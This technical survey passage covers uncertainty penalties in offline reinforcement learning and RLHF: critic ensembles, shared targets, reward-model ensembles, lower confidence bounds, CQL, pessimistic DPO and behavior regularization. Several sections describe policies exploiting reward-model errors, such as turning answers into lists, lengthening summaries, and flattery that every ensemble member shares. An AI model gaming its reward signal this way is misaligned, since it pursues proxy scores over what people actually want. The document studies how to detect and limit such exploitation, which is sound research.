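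In the earlier expert-data example, the critic fitted a line with slope 0.2, so the actor moved to *a* = 1, where the estimate was 1.1 and the true value was 0. Suppose the slopes in an ensemble average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.01. At *a* = 1, which is 0.5 away from the expert's typical action, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.005, and taking the minimum of even 500 critics lowers the estimate by only 0.015. If the slopes had a standard deviation of 1, taking the minimum of ten critics would lower it by 0.8, to 0.3, and the actor would stay near the expert's actions, where the estimate is about 1.

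Their second method, EDAC, pushes the critics' slopes at recorded actions apart by adding the average cosine similarity between them to the loss. On the Hopper tasks, EDAC needed fewer than 50 critics, while SAC-N needed 200 to 500. EDAC's average score of 85.2 was about the same as SAC-N's. It helped more when data were scarce. With 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand manipulating a pen, EDAC scored 52.1 and SAC-N scored 9.5.

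EDAC creates some of this disagreement itself, because its loss pushes the critics' slopes apart whether or not the data leave them uncertain. Near a recorded action, the result resembles a simple penalty on distance from the data. But the actors trained with SAC-N and EDAC chose a wider range of actions than CQL's actor did, so these methods do more than keep the actor near the data.

Later work found alternatives to very large ensembles that need less computation. The method in *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) used larger batches of records and scored 126.1 with ten critics on data from a four-legged robot, while SAC-N scored 121.5 with 50. According to *UNIQ*, ReBRAC, a carefully tuned method with two critics and a penalty for straying from recorded actions, can match or exceed EDAC. In *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), performance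 generally improved with the first few critics and then leveled off. A second critic can still matter, since *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that ReBRAC did worse on two tasks without its ensemble, although the paper's own method needs only one critic.

### Shared and independent targets

All the critics in SAC-N and EDAC train towards the same target, which is computed from the lowest of their estimates for the next action. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that shared pessimistic targets can turn the intended penalty into a bonus.

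This can happen because lowering one estimate may raise another. Suppose a critic fits a straight line to its targets for two recorded actions, 0 and 1. Its estimate for action 2 is then 2Q(1) − Q(0), so lowering the target for action 0 by 1 raises the estimate for action 2 by 1. Neural networks generalize in more complicated ways, but lowering their targets in one place can also raise their estimates elsewhere.

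Ghasemipour and colleagues analyze very wide networks, whose estimates depend linearly on their targets. Let the matrix C contain the weight of each recorded step's target in the estimate for each next action, and let δ be the part of those estimates that comes from a critic's random starting weights. If the method subtracts one standard deviation (SD), the total penalty after many rounds is

- Independent targets: SD[(1 + γC + γ²C² + …) δ]
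- Shared targets: (1 + γC + γ²C² + …) SD[δ]

With independent targets, each critic uses its own estimates in its targets, and the method subtracts the standard deviation only when it scores actions for the actor. Because a standard deviation can't be negative, this subtraction never gives an action a bonus. Shared targets carry the penalties from step to step, and the negative entries in C can make the sum of the penalties negative, which turns it into a bonus.

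For example, suppose δ has independent standard deviations of 1 for action A and 3 for action B, and the target that contains B's estimate has a discounted weight of −0.5 in A's estimate. With shared targets, the penalty on A is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, which is a bonus of 0.5. With independent targets, the penalty is √(1² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.8. Independent targets therefore guarantee that A's final estimate is below the ensemble's average, though it may still exceed A's true value.

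To check that this can happen, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with linear critics and small random datasets. After excluding runs in which the values could diverge, they found a bonus for at least one state-action pair in 221 of the remaining runs, or at least 22% of them. But these datasets were artificial, and in a simple chain-shaped task, shared targets gave about the same lower bound as independent ones.

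The benchmark results are stronger evidence. On two datasets from the large maze, an ensemble of four independent critics scored 46.8 and 58.2. Increasing the ensemble to 64 raised the scores to 72.6 and 71.4. Implicit Q-learning, the best earlier method, had scored 39.6 and 47.5. Versions with shared targets differed by only two lines of code but failed completely on the maze tasks with both ensemble sizes.

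This seems to conflict with An and colleagues' success with shared targets. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d and found that with four critics, a shared minimum did about as well as independent targets, but with 64, it got much worse on seven of 12 datasets. SAC-N needed very different numbers of critics on different datasets, so a fixed 64 may have made the penalty too strong on some. The mazes also require the agent to combine parts of many recorded routes, which depends more on passing values back over many steps.

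Some recent methods still use shared targets. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) trains ten critics towards a shared target that subtracts a multiple of their spread, set to 0.5 for most tasks and zero for mazes with a humanoid robot. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), two sets of value estimates share targets, and the gap between them tends to widen where the data provide little information. The paper uses this gap to rank treatments, but cautions that it is neither a calibrated measure of uncertainty nor a probability that a treatment is safe.

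Ghasemipour and colleagues found that even with independent targets, their ensemble could need an additional CQL-style penalty when the dataset was narrow, as with expert data. Sixty-four critics that shared all but their last layer trained eight times as fast as 64 separate networks, but in the mazes they failed with most settings.

### Penalties on reward-model disagreement

Ensembles are also the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested them in Gao and colleagues' setup, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and smaller proxies. Each ensemble had five proxies, which trained on the same comparisons and differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. They tried three ways of combining the scores:

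- *Mean*: the average score.
- *Worst case*: the lowest score, as in SAC-N.
- *Variance-penalized*: the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose four of five proxies score one response at 2 and the fifth scores it at −1, while all five score a second response at 1. The first response has the higher mean, 1.4 to 1. The second has the higher worst-case score, 1 to −1, and the higher variance-penalized score with λ = 0.5, 1 to 0.68. If the fifth proxy also scored the first response at 2, that response would rank higher under all three rules, whether or not it was good.

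Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

score = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

where E averages over the possible rewards *r*. As β grows, the score approaches the mean, and as β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst case. For large β, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance-penalized score with λ = 1/(2β).

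Coste and colleagues also ran experiments with a random 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement between human labelers. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three rules outperformed a single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Optimizing the mean still led to overoptimization with noisy labels, but optimizing the other two did not.

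Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The worst-case and variance-penalized scores reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). With a single proxy, preventing overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. With noisy labels, the variance among the proxies' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized their mean, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. The penalty therefore kept the policy away from responses on which the proxies disagreed.

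The random label flips in this experiment favor ensembles, because they bring the average scores of good and bad responses closer together without reversing their order. People who consistently prefer flattery would give every proxy the same wrong target, a case Coste and colleagues did not test.

Taking the minimum can also fail for reward models because their scores have no fixed zero point. One member may score everything 3 points lower than the others, in which case the minimum almost always comes from that member and the ensemble behaves like a single model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps them centered near zero. Critics don't have this problem because they all estimate a return in the same units.

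### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues also asked how different an ensemble's members need to be. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task. Models of the same size had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but they differed when used to select responses. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, models that shared its pretraining rated that response higher than models that didn't. Two models with different pretraining picked different responses out of 16 more than half the time.

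They then compared ensembles of five reward models that shared the same pretraining with ensembles of five whose pretraining differed. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used a larger reward model to measure how often the selected summary beat one from the reference policy. The win rate was 85.3% with an average single model, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 90% with one that varied the pretraining seed. Coste and colleagues' proxies shared their pretraining, so their experiment used the weaker type of ensemble.

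During reinforcement learning, the score from the larger model often fell as optimization continued. This was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. But the larger model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it probably shared some of their errors. Evaluation with a language model not trained on those comparisons showed more overoptimization.

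Eisenstein and colleagues identified five habits that even different pretraining did not prevent:

- When trained to be helpful, the policy wrote about half its answers as lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the comparisons were lists, among both preferred and rejected ones.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied about twice as much text from the original post.
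- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- They also left out more of the numbers.

The comparisons slightly favored longer summaries, and the reward models extrapolated this preference to summaries far longer than those in their training data. This fits the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. The lists are harder to explain, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves into regions where all the reward models make the same extrapolation errors, and cite earlier work in which ensembles underestimated uncertainty far from their training data.

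Shared errors may also limit ensembles in newer comparisons. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a reward model with several specialized components and merged them into one network. When four or six components were active at a time during training, the merged model generally led to higher gold scores than an ensemble of four reward models, whichever rule was used to combine the ensemble's scores. Gold scores with the merged model still fell somewhat after peaking. Here too, the gold model had learned from the same preference data as the proxies.

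### What five correlated members are worth

How much averaging helps depends on the correlation between the members' errors. Suppose J members have errors e₁ to e_J, each with variance σ², and the average correlation between pairs is ρ. The variance of their sum contains J variances and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ² on average. Dividing the sum by J divides its variance by J², so the average error has variance

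(Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

For five members with a correlation of 0.5, this variance is σ²(0.2 + 0.4) = 0.6σ², the same as for 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 independent members. A hundred members would be equivalent to only 1.98 independent ones, and no number of members could be equivalent to more than two, because the variance can't fall below ρσ² = 0.5σ².

If a single ensemble member's errors on 100 responses are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the largest error is 2.51σ on average. Averaging five members whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 reduces this to 2.51σ × √0.6 ≈ 1.94σ. If the five members' errors were independent of each other, it would be 1.12σ.

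Afrin and Shihab measured an effective size of about 1.5 for an ensemble of four reward models, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors. They estimated these errors by comparing the models with another learned judge. The judge's own errors made the four models look more correlated than they were, so the true effective size may be higher.

Another test used five reward models to pick one of 32 answers to each of a set of school math problems. Picking by the mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, while the minimum score and a variance-type penalty each gave 10.8%, and the best single model gave 7.5%. None of the combining rules differed reliably from the mean. On average, groups of five scored 2.8 percentage points higher than single models. The small language model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so these results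 may not apply to stronger models.

### Why disagreement cannot reveal shared error

The average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean measures disagreement. If the members differ only through errors of this kind, it averages

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

In the example of five, the disagreement is 0.4σ² and the variance of the average error is 0.6σ², which sum to σ². At a fixed σ², a higher correlation therefore lowers disagreement and raises the error that remains after averaging. Agreement among the members does not show that they are right, because they may all be wrong in the same way.

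Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores can distinguish these cases. Each member's score for a response is the response's true quality plus that member's error, or r_j = q + e_j. If h is any function of the responses that averages to zero, replacing q with q + h and every e_j with e_j − h changes the error the members share. But h cancels in the sum, so every score stays the same, and so does every measure of disagreement.

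For example, suppose five reward models all give a flattering answer 3 and a plain answer 1. Both of these accounts fit the scores:

| Answer | Score from every member | Quality and error if the members are right | Quality and error if they share an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 3 | 3 and 0 | 1 and +2 |
| Plain | 1 | 1 and 0 | 3 and −2 |

Here h is −2 for the flattering answer and +2 for the plain one. The two accounts differ on which answer is better, and a sixth model that gave the same scores would also be consistent with both.

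Resolving this requires an outside measure of quality or an assumption about the errors. An outside measure usually has errors too. If its noise has variance τ², subtracting the measure from each member's score adds the same noise to every estimated error. This noise looks like shared error and raises the variance of the estimated average error by τ². Afrin and Shihab remove it by using two outside measures with independent errors. They estimate the members' errors separately with each measure, then calculate the covariance between the two sets of estimates.

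Good outside measures are scarce for open-ended writing. When Afrin and Shihab had two judges from different model families score the same responses, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Math answers can be checked exactly, but with 80 pairs of answers, Afrin and Shihab's bound on the exploitable error was still too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful bound would take about 100,000 pairs.

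### Where the parallel holds and fails

The proof also applies to critics' estimates for actions missing from the dataset. Recorded rewards constrain the estimates for recorded actions, but if all the critics overrate a missing action equally, nothing in the data reveals the error. The actor then learns to favour that action, much as the language model learned to favour lists. Running the actor in a simulator gives an independent measure of its performance, which open-ended writing lacks.

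In both offline reinforcement learning and reward modeling, separate networks gave more useful disagreement than networks with shared parts, but keeping them separate takes far more compute for reward models. Critics for simulated robots are small networks that start from random weights, and An and colleagues' training time per step only doubled when they went from two critics to 500. Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, so making them differ as much as Eisenstein and colleagues did requires a separate pretraining run for each. *RewardUQ* lists designs that need less compute because they train only small output layers or adapters on top of a shared model. These designs are likely to keep any errors that come from the shared model, as the critics with shared layers may have done in the mazes.

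Bootstrapping creates a problem for critic ensembles that ensembles of frozen reward models don't have. A critic's penalty enters the Bellman target, and later training passes it back to earlier states. Penalties accumulate across steps, as errors do, so the right penalty strength depends on the number of steps. A penalty on a frozen reward model's score applies once per response. The results with shared targets are therefore little guide to RLHF, and the need for hundreds of critics on one dataset is no reason to train hundreds of reward models. Coste and colleagues saw little improvement beyond four or five reward models.

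The larger difference is that more data would correct errors the critics share, but not errors the reward models learn from people. If all the critics overrate an untried action, records of that action would correct them, because the recorded rewards are right by the benchmark's standard. Reward models that learn from the same people also learn those people's consistent mistakes. Five reward models trained on few comparisons may disagree about an answer that most people wrongly prefer, but with thousands of comparisons all five will rank it first, and a penalty on disagreement will no longer lower its score.

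## Pessimism and what the data must cover

Taking the lowest of several critics' estimates penalizes uncertainty, but it doesn't specify how large the penalty should be or what the penalty guarantees. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) provided a rule for the penalty's size and a guarantee for offline reinforcement learning, and later work adapted its argument to reward models.

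### Estimate minus penalty

Their rule replaces each estimate with a lower confidence bound,

L(s, a) = estimate(s, a) − Γ(s, a)

and picks the action with the highest L. The penalty Γ has to be large enough that, with high probability, all the estimates are off by at most Γ at the same time. Some programs that explore online add the same quantity as a bonus, so that they try actions they know little about. Jin and colleagues only flip its sign.

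For a single decision, the guarantee takes one line. Let *w* be the action with the highest lower bound and *b* any other action. If no error exceeds Γ, then

V(w) ≥ L(w) ≥ L(b) ≥ V(b) − 2Γ(b)

The first step holds because L never exceeds the true value, and the second because *w* has the highest L. The third holds because the estimate for b is too low by at most Γ(b), and the rule subtracts another Γ(b). So *w* is worse than b by at most 2Γ(b), however uncertain the other actions are.

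In the example of the hundred options, a Γ of 3.5 standard deviations covers all hundred errors about 95% of the time. Subtracting it lowers the best unsupported estimate from 4.87 to −5.6 and the best supported one from about 3.5 to 0. The rule then picks a supported option, worth about 1.75 on average, whereas choosing the highest raw estimate gave one worth 0.9. But the supported option's lower bound of 0 is well below 1.75, so the rule now underestimates the value of its choice instead of overestimating it.

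For longer tasks, Jin and colleagues work backward from the last step and use the lower bound on the next state's value in each target. The resulting policy's regret is at most twice the sum of the penalties that the best policy would encounter.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) gives an explicit formula for Γ, the penalty subtracted from value estimates, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. If the features only identify the action, Γ is c/√(N + 1), where N is the number of records of that action and c is a constant. The paper also proves that no method can do much better in the worst case than one using this penalty. Deep networks have no such formula. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) estimates Γ from the disagreement among members of an ensemble, so Γ is too small wherever the members share an error.

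### Splitting the regret

Jin and colleagues also show where regret comes from. Let *e* be the new error at each step, meaning the amount by which an estimate exceeds the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Then

regret = E[Σe along the learned policy's path] − E[Σe along the best policy's path] + optimization error

They call the first part spurious correlation. The policy and the errors come from the same data, so the policy tends to visit states and actions where the errors are positive. If someone had fixed the policy without looking at the data, unbiased errors would average zero along its path. This selection effect is the optimizer's curse, summed over steps.

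The second part is called intrinsic uncertainty. The best policy doesn't depend on the data, so its actions aren't selected for having large errors in their estimated values. The last part compares the estimated values of the actions taken by the best policy and the learned policy. It is never positive if the learned policy always takes the action with the highest estimate.

Without a penalty, the first part is 4.2 for the hundred options (an estimate of 5.1 minus a true value of 0.9), and the second is zero on average. The truly best option has an average estimate of 2.5, so the last part is 2.5 − 5.1 = −2.6. The regret is 4.2 − 2.6 = 1.6. With a valid Γ, no estimate is too high, so the first part cannot be positive. The second part remains, and Jin and colleagues prove that no method can eliminate it.

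### Covering one policy or all policies

The guarantee depends on Γ only along the best policy's path, so the data need to cover only that policy. A common measure of coverage is the largest ratio of a policy's probability for an action to the data's probability for it. Suppose physicians gave drug A to 990 patients and drug B to ten. A policy that always prescribes A has a ratio of 1/0.99 ≈ 1.01, and one that always prescribes B has a ratio of 100. Single-policy coverage uses the ratio for the policy we hope to match, while all-policy coverage uses the largest ratio for any policy, which is 100 here.

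A ratio is infinite if the policy takes an action that the data never contain. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. Language models can write practically any text, so no dataset can provide all-policy coverage for them.

Suppose each patient's result varies with a standard deviation of 1, and one drug is better than the other by 0.2. The table shows how often each rule prescribes the worse drug, with Γ set to two standard deviations of each estimate.

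| Rule | A is better | B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 26% | 26% |
| Highest lower bound | 1% | 88% |

Pessimism relies on good behavior already being common in the data. If drugs A and B were equally likely to be better, choosing the higher lower bound would pick the worse drug more often than choosing the higher estimate. Pessimism helps when many options are rare in the data. If nine drugs like B each have ten records and are 0.2 worse than A, one of them has the highest estimate 94% of the time, but the highest lower bound only 7% of the time. An actor or a language model chooses among far more than nine poorly tested options.

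### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid calculating Γ and build the pessimism into the critic's training. Their loss, for the version with a fixed number of actions, is

α · E[log Σₐ e^Q(s, a)] − α · E[Q(s, a) for recorded actions] + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

- The first term is a smooth version of the maximum over actions. Minimizing it lowers the estimates, mostly the highest ones.
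- The second term raises the estimates of recorded actions again.
- The third is the ordinary Bellman error.

The coefficient α sets how strongly the first two terms count. If the critic is a table, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α · (μ(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1)

where π_b is the behavior policy and μ is a policy that takes each action with probability proportional to e^Q. The penalty is thus a coverage ratio minus 1. If μ prescribes each drug half the time, B loses 49α and A gains about 0.5α.

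The second term therefore weakens the guarantee for individual actions. Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy's estimated value, averaged over its own actions, does not exceed its true value if α is large enough and the policy changes slowly. The estimate for a common action may still be too high. Without the second term, every action's estimate is a lower bound, but the bounds are looser. The proofs cover tables, linear critics and a class of very wide networks, but not ordinary deep critics.

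To check the bound in practice, they compared each critic's average estimate with the return its policy earned. Negative numbers in the table are underestimates.

| Hopper data | Conservative Q-learning | Without the second term | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre policy | −7 | −157 | 885,000 |
| Mediocre and expert | −43 | −151 | 24,050 |
| Many different policies | −11 | −23 | 2,470 |

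The ensemble's failure on the first dataset fits An and colleagues' later finding that it needs 500 critics. Conservative Q-learning also scored far higher than earlier methods on some mixed data. On a mixture of random and expert walking, it scored 91.1, while the best earlier method scored 2.7. On data from a single policy, it scored about the same as the best earlier method.

Its underestimation follows from the formula. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the penalty at each step, averaged over the policy's actions, is α times the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the policy and the behavior policy. This average penalty is about 24α for the policy that prescribes each drug half the time. Bootstrapping then adds up these penalties, as it does errors.

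The ratio also does not measure uncertainty. Ten times as many records of both drugs would cut Γ to about a third but leave the ratio at 100, so someone has to lower α as the data grow. In the same paper, conservative Q-learning did worse as the share of random data in a mixture with expert data rose. If the expert supplied half the records in a state and the random policy never chose the expert's action, the penalty for always copying the expert is α. If the expert supplied a tenth, the penalty is 9α, even if that tenth amounts to thousands of records.

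### Pessimistic reward models

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, applied lower confidence bounds to RLHF. They assume that the reward is linear in known features of the prompt and response, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. They fit the reward in the usual way, then score each policy by the lowest average reward it gets under any reward function close enough to the fitted one.

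Pessimism from offline reinforcement learning needs one change when a reward model is trained on comparisons. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them provides information about the second feature but none about the first, so the absolute score of either response is completely uncertain. That uncertainty doesn't affect the choice between them, because they share the same first feature. Zhu and colleagues therefore penalize uncertainty about a response's score relative to that of a reference feature vector, and suggest using the most common vector in the data as the reference. A critic that learns from recorded rewards doesn't need a reference vector.

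They construct a case with four possible responses in which the policy that maximizes the fitted reward has an average regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons people make. The pessimistic policy's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons. For a simpler example, suppose all comparisons but one are between responses A and B, and the last is between B and C, which is worse than B by 1 point. C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, and if it wins, the fitted reward puts C far above B. More comparisons of A with B would not correct this.

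In simulations, increasing the number of comparisons from 10 to 500 made the fitted reward steadily more accurate on the kinds of difference that people had judged, but did not improve the policy that maximized it. The theory is for linear rewards, and Zhu and colleagues say that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network. They suggest penalizing departures from the original policy instead, though this KL penalty may not provide enough pessimism. They also assume that people's choices follow the true reward, so the theory does not cover cases where those choices reflect the wrong target.

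### An effective reward from a distribution

The formula that Hahami and colleagues use to unify the rules for combining reward models, −β log E[e^(−r/β)], has a simple form when the uncertainty about a response's reward is Gaussian. With mean m and standard deviation σ,

E[e^(−r/β)] = e^(−m/β + σ²/(2β²))

and taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

effective reward = m − σ²/(2β)

Suppose one response has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With β = 0.5, their effective rewards are 1 and 1.46, so the second ranks higher. With β = 5, they are 1.9 and about 1.5, so the first ranks higher. This penalty is proportional to the variance, so doubling σ quadruples it, while the Γ of a confidence bound usually grows with the standard deviation.

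Hahami and colleagues derive the minus sign by assuming an adversary that chooses the reward distribution, subject to a KL penalty for moving it away from the reward model's distribution. They also give a Bayesian derivation without an adversary, which yields m + σ²/(2β), a bonus for uncertainty. The mathematics is equally compatible with both signs, so the case for pessimism has to rest on the expectation that optimization will exploit errors.

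They propose using the β of the RLHF objective, so that developers would not have to tune a separate penalty. But raising β to keep the policy closer to the reference would then also weaken the penalty on uncertainty, and they concede that the two coefficients need not be equal. The Gaussian formula can also make the penalty too large when the ensemble is small. In the earlier example, where four reward models score a response at 2 and a fifth scores it at −1, the Gaussian formula with β = 0.25 gives −1.48, which is below every member's score, while the exact formula gives −0.60. With five members, the estimated variance also has a typical error of about 71%.

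### Agreement between preference-trained policies

DPO has no separate reward model from which to subtract a penalty. Some earlier pessimistic versions of DPO require the probability that the data source assigned to each response, or a known policy that covers the data well. Developers often have neither, because datasets such as UltraFeedback contain responses from proprietary models like GPT-4. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents a pessimistic version that requires neither.

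Their method splits the comparisons into equal parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. It then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of these policies gives it, apart from a correction for each prompt. Ignoring that correction, suppose two policies give responses A, B and C these probabilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
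| Second policy | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Lower of the two | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Combined policy | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

To sample from the combined policy, a program draws a response from the first policy and then decides whether to keep it. The chance of keeping it is the lower of the two policies' probabilities for that response, divided by the first policy's probability. The program would always keep responses A and C, but would keep B only a quarter of the time. It needs more draws when the policies agree less.

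Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee, for finite sets of prompts and responses, that depends only on single-policy coverage, whereas ordinary DPO's guarantee depends on all-policy coverage. In their experiments, the method consistently improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and also worked well with a 34-billion-parameter model. Separate data make the policies' sampling errors independent, but don't remove mistakes that most people share.

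### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure uncertainty without an ensemble. They train a small network on a language model's answers to school math problems from GSM8K to predict a reward model's internal features for each answer. The network should predict well for familiar kinds of response and badly for unusual ones. Its squared error serves as Γ, and best-of-n picks the response with the highest reward minus a multiple of this error.

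The test used answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with up to n = 512 answers per question. The first number in each cell is the highest accuracy at any n, and the second is the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
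| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, the best results came from using the penalty alone, which means picking the most typical answer, so adding the reward model's scores made the results worse there. This complicates the usual account of pessimism, in which the penalty corrects a useful estimate. Some of the penalty's benefit may come from format, since in one of the paper's examples the reward model gave its highest score to a long, wrong solution that also didn't follow the required answer format.

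Accuracy depended on which features the small network learned to predict. With the reward model's features, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was 81.0%. It was at most 74.9% when the network instead learned to predict the output of a random network, a common technique for encouraging exploration. Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more closely but led to slightly worse choices of response, perhaps because they also predicted well for unusual responses.

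This penalty doesn't depend on disagreement between ensemble members, so it could catch an error they all share, but only if the response is unusual. It would not catch flattery from a model that flatters all the time, because such a response isn't unusual.

### Pessimism's Paradox

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that more conservative offline training led to more reward-model exploitation during later online training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of β, where a higher value keeps the model closer to its reference policy. They then trained each version online on GSM8K questions to maximize the average score from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and used the share of correct answers as the true score.

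To measure damage, they divide the proxy score and the true score each by its starting size, then add up the difference over training, counting only the periods when the scaled proxy score is higher.

| β in offline training | Damage | Average disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The rank correlation between β and damage is 1.0, but it rests on three conditions. Three values can come in six orders, so this one would appear by chance one time in six, and the reported p < 0.05 is not achievable with so few points. The perfect fit of their power law also means little, as they acknowledge, because a curve with three free constants can pass through three points.

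The measure of damage is another weakness. The difference was negative for most of training, and in the least conservative run it fell to about −3 million. One of the starting scores in the denominator was probably zero or close to it. Dividing each run by its own starting scores makes the three totals hard to compare, and the measure excludes all negative periods.

β also changed the online phase, because Sahoo and colleagues made the penalty for leaving the offline-trained model proportional to it. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of conservative offline training from that of a stronger penalty online.

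Their explanation is that a high β makes responses less varied and concentrates them where the reward models disagree. But the three models' responses were almost equally varied before online training (an entropy of 0.81 to 0.82), and the most conservative model's responses became slightly more varied during it. Their proof also shows that entropy rises with β, which is the opposite of the claim it is meant to support. Responses from the more conservative models were slightly closer to the reward models' training data, although the reward models disagreed more about them.

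Even if this result were solid, it would not contradict the theory, because the guarantees apply to a policy that maximizes a lower bound on its value. In the online phase, Sahoo and colleagues' models maximized the average score of the three reward models, with nothing subtracted for disagreement.

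## Keeping the policy near the data

Instead of lowering the estimated values of uncertain actions, behavior regularization keeps the actor close to the behavior policy, where extrapolation error is small. Most of these methods maximize

E[Q(s, a)] − α · D(π, behavior policy)

where D is some measure of distance and α sets its weight. The objective is still in use: Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from it.

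Fujimoto and colleagues built the restriction into the choice of action. Their method, batch-constrained Q-learning, generates several candidate actions, shifts each by a limited amount, and takes the one with the highest Q-value. This is imitation when there is one candidate and no shift, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of candidates and the limit on the shift grow.

### Penalties on distance

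Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a framework that covers most of the early methods, so that they could change one design choice at a time. One choice is where to put the penalty. *Policy regularization* subtracts αD only when training the actor. A *value penalty* also subtracts it inside the critic's target:

r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − α · D(π, behavior policy in s′)]

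With a value penalty, the critic propagates penalties for later departures from the data back to earlier states. The actor therefore avoids actions that lead to states where it would have to leave the data, whereas policy regularization penalizes departures only at the current state.

Wu and colleagues tested both versions, the value penalty and policy regularization, on four simulated robots with five datasets each. They measured distance in four ways, including KL divergence, and none was consistently best. The value penalty did slightly better than policy regularization but was slightly more sensitive to its settings. SAC without regularization worked on only one of the four robots.

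The learning rate and penalty strength mattered more than the choice of variant. For each variant, Wu and colleagues searched over both settings and kept the combination that performed best in the real environment. When they reused settings tuned for another distance measure, KL wrongly appeared inferior. A hospital could not run this search on patients, and the learned Q-values were a poor guide to the best settings.

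*BRAC+* (2021) proves that Q-values can diverge even when the policy update is regularized, and adds a penalty on the critic's gradient to prevent this.

### The cloning term of TD3+BC

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argued that there is no fundamental reason to prefer one distance over another, and chose the simplest. TD3+BC trains the actor to maximize

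E[λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²]

where *a* is the recorded action. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) places it in Wu and colleagues' family, with squared error as the distance.

The Q-value and squared-error terms have different units. If actions lie between −1 and 1, the squared error is at most 4, while Q can be in the hundreds. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set λ to 2.5 divided by the average absolute Q-value. If Q averages 250, λ is 0.01. Doubling all the rewards halves λ, so the balance between the two terms stays the same.

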